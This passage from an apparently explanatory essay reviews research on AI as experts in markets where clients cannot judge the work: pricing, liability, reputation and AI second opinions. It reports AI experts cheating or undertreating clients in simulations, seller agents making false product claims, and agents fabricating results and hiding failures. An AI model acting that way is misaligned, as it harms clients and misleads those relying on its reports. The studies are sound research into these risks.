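| AI, no stated objective | 77% | 100% | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| AI, own income | 67% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| AI, fairness | 100% | 2% | 4% | 94% | Under 1% |
| AI, total income | 100% | 6% | 7% | 100% | 3% |

Repetition brought clients back because experts cut their prices in the first few rounds, but it did not make selfish experts honest. With neither protection, clients of the experts with no stated objective paid 4.66 on average for a treatment that would cure only half of them. Their expected gain was 0.34, compared with the 1.6 they would have received by leaving.

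Human experts were often dishonest, while the AI experts were dishonest almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence of instructions. The kinder instructions also had drawbacks. When clients had neither protection, AI experts told to be fair overtreated 26% of those with small problems, presumably because a cheap cure would have left the client much better off than the expert. AI experts told to maximize total income charged so little in these markets that they lost money.

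Trade was also more concentrated with AI experts. Human experts who had any clients had 1.5 on average, while AI experts with no stated objective who had any clients had 3.0. All four AI clients were copies of one model and saw the same prices, so it is not surprising that they often chose the same seller.

Erlei and Meub conclude that input verifiability can make AI markets worse. When the AI had no stated objective, total income fell from 14.6 to 8.0 per round, out of a possible 24. But chance may explain much of this drop. Nearly every client got the cheap treatment, so the share cured should equal the share who had a small problem. The clients' reported earnings imply that this share was about 63% without input verifiability and 40% with it. Both should have been close to 50%, which would have put total income at about 11 without input verifiability and 12 with it. The reported effects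 of reputation on income, which vary in direction with the objective, look unreliable for the same reason. The rates of trade and undertreatment depend much less on which problems clients happened to have.

### Do the simulations describe real AI services?

These experiments show that a model will cheat clients in a game when told to maximize its owner's income. More worryingly, GPT-5.1 also cheated with no stated objective. However, its instructions told it to act as a participant and find a strategy, and reminded it that it had no legal obligation to solve the client's problem. A model might take that to mean it should play to win. A chatbot answering a medical question has different instructions and earns nothing by withholding a treatment. The results probably apply best to AI agents that a seller has told to increase profits.

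The experts in both simulations also knew the right treatment in every case. Real models are often wrong because they do not know the answer, and no change to their objective would fix that.

Results for one model may not hold for another. When Erlei ran markets without outcome liability, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both experts and clients, experts told to maximize total income attracted no clients. GPT-5.1 experts with the same instruction attracted nearly all clients. Newer models have since replaced both.

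*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI models differ as sellers. An AI agent wrote sales descriptions for real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, with instructions only to get each tool chosen more often. Other AI agents then chose tools from the descriptions alone. Sellers running on all five models exaggerated, but four of the models averaged at most 0.8 claims per description that contradicted the evidence they had about their own tool. The fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 4.7 on the Amazon tools. Its descriptions cut buyers' success rate on those tools from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate from choosing at random, while buyers facing the other four models kept their success rates. A study that used only one of these models could therefore have found either a serious problem or a mild one.

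AI agents can also misreport their work when nobody has told them to make money. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 popular agents on tasks they could not complete as instructed. It found that agents guessed or simulated results, hid what had gone wrong, and fabricated documents. This resembles overcharging, since the user gets a report of work the agent did not do. Adding instructions to prevent this misreporting helped only a little.

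### Competition between AI providers

A company might still offer reliable AI if clients would pay more for it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which two companies each choose between a cheap AI and a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A company can pay for truthful certification, but only some users understand it, and the others choose by price and speed.

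Suppose the reliable model saves each user $2 in mistakes, adds waiting time worth $0.20, and costs the company an extra $0.30 to run. The net gain is $1.50 per user, before the cost of building the model. If only 20% of users understand the certificate, the average user appears to gain just 0.2 × $2 − $0.20, or $0.20. That is less than the extra running cost, so neither company has a reason to build the better model unless it can cheaply get more users to understand its certificate. Zhang and colleagues call it a quality trap when both companies stay with the cheap model even though a market with one reliable provider would be better overall.

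Zhang and colleagues compare three remedies. Clearer certificates increase the number of users who will pay for reliability. A minimum standard bans the cheap model, which makes sense for medical advice but takes away a useful tool from someone who only wants help with a birthday speech. Liability works even if no user understands quality. If the cheap model's extra mistakes cost its provider $0.25 per user in damages, the reliable model's extra running cost is in effect only $0.05, and offering it can be profitable. As with human experts, though, someone has to prove that the AI caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues also warn that too much liability could make providers refuse harmless requests.

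### Reputation

The model by Zhang and colleagues leaves out reputation because users may never learn that an answer was wrong. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) instead assumes that users notice every hallucination, meaning a false answer or a false claim to have done something. In its model, companies buy answers from AI models, check them, and resell them. Users cannot see how carefully a company checks, but they leave for good after a hallucination, so a company that expects to keep its users for a long time has a reason to check.

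The price has to include enough profit that the company would lose more from users leaving than it would save by not checking answers. With the numbers from the paper's example, checking that costs 0.125 per answer cuts the hallucination rate from 20% to about 10%. To make checking worthwhile, the company must also earn a profit of about 0.19 per answer. If users noticed only a quarter of hallucinations, the required profit would double to about 0.38. If they noticed one in ten, it would be about 0.78, more than six times the cost of checking.

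Iyidogan and Ozkes predict more careful checking and higher prices in markets such as law and medicine, where more users have a lot to lose from a wrong answer. But users often cannot recognize a wrong answer in these fields. A reputation for accuracy would then depend on the mistakes that are easy to spot, such as a citation to a case that does not exist.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) gives further reasons why ratings may fail for AI agents. An agent can learn to do well on whatever test determines its rating, and its skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Ratings can also be based on anything from a quick automatic check to an expensive expert review. Chishti proposes separate ratings for different kinds of work, with a record of how strict each check was.

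In Erlei and Meub's simulation, letting clients recognize experts had little effect on honesty. With neither protection, recognition reduced undertreatment by experts with no stated objective from almost 100% to 87%, but selfish experts still undertreated everyone. Clients kept returning to experts who had cost them money as long as those experts charged low prices.

### AI as a second opinion

AI can also work for the client. A patient can get a chatbot's comments on a dentist's treatment plan in seconds, without paying for an appointment with a second dentist, and the chatbot doesn't make money from fillings.

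In *Trust, but Verify*, Kim (2025) studies how cheaper checking changes both the price and the advice. A single expert must cure the client but can pass off a small problem as a big one. After hearing the recommendation, the client can pay for information about the problem, and better information costs more. In the numerical example, a quarter of clients have a big problem and value a cure at 5, while the rest value it at 3.

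If checking is impossible, clients have to refuse half of all recommendations for the expensive treatment to keep the expert honest, which leaves many big problems untreated. If checking is free, the expert is honest and every client gets the right treatment, but the expert can charge the treatment's full value. The client gains nothing in either case. If checking is possible but not free, clients will pay for it only if the treatment's price leaves them something to gain, so the expert charges less. At one moderate cost of checking, the price of the expensive treatment falls from 5 to about 4.83.

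Kim concludes that AI tools will help clients by making checking affordable, as long as it does not become free. The benefit to clients in this example is small, at most about 0.04 on average. The result that free checking is worthless to them also depends on the market having only one expert. Competing experts could not easily charge the full value of a cure, so their clients would presumably keep more of the benefit.

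Kim's clients can buy information as accurate as they are willing to pay for. A client who asks a second AI to check the first may get much less accuracy, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion of verification.

Suppose two AI models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is about 6%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine AI judges, the chance is about 13%. Agreement is still evidence that the answer is right, but a client who assumes independence and accepts the answers on which the models agree will be wrong about twice as often as expected. Asking the same model again may add almost no evidence.

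An AI is probably more useful for checking a person who profits from the treatment. Its mistakes are less likely to coincide with a dentist's exaggerations, and it can point out that guidelines advise against filling slight decay without being a better dentist. It would be less help in catching a mistake the whole profession makes, since it learned from the profession's writing. It also knows only what the client can describe or upload, whereas a second dentist can examine the tooth.

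Clients may do best to keep the AI's opinion to themselves until they have a recommendation, then use it to decide whether to accept. In the German laptop experiment, customers lost money on average by mentioning their own diagnosis.
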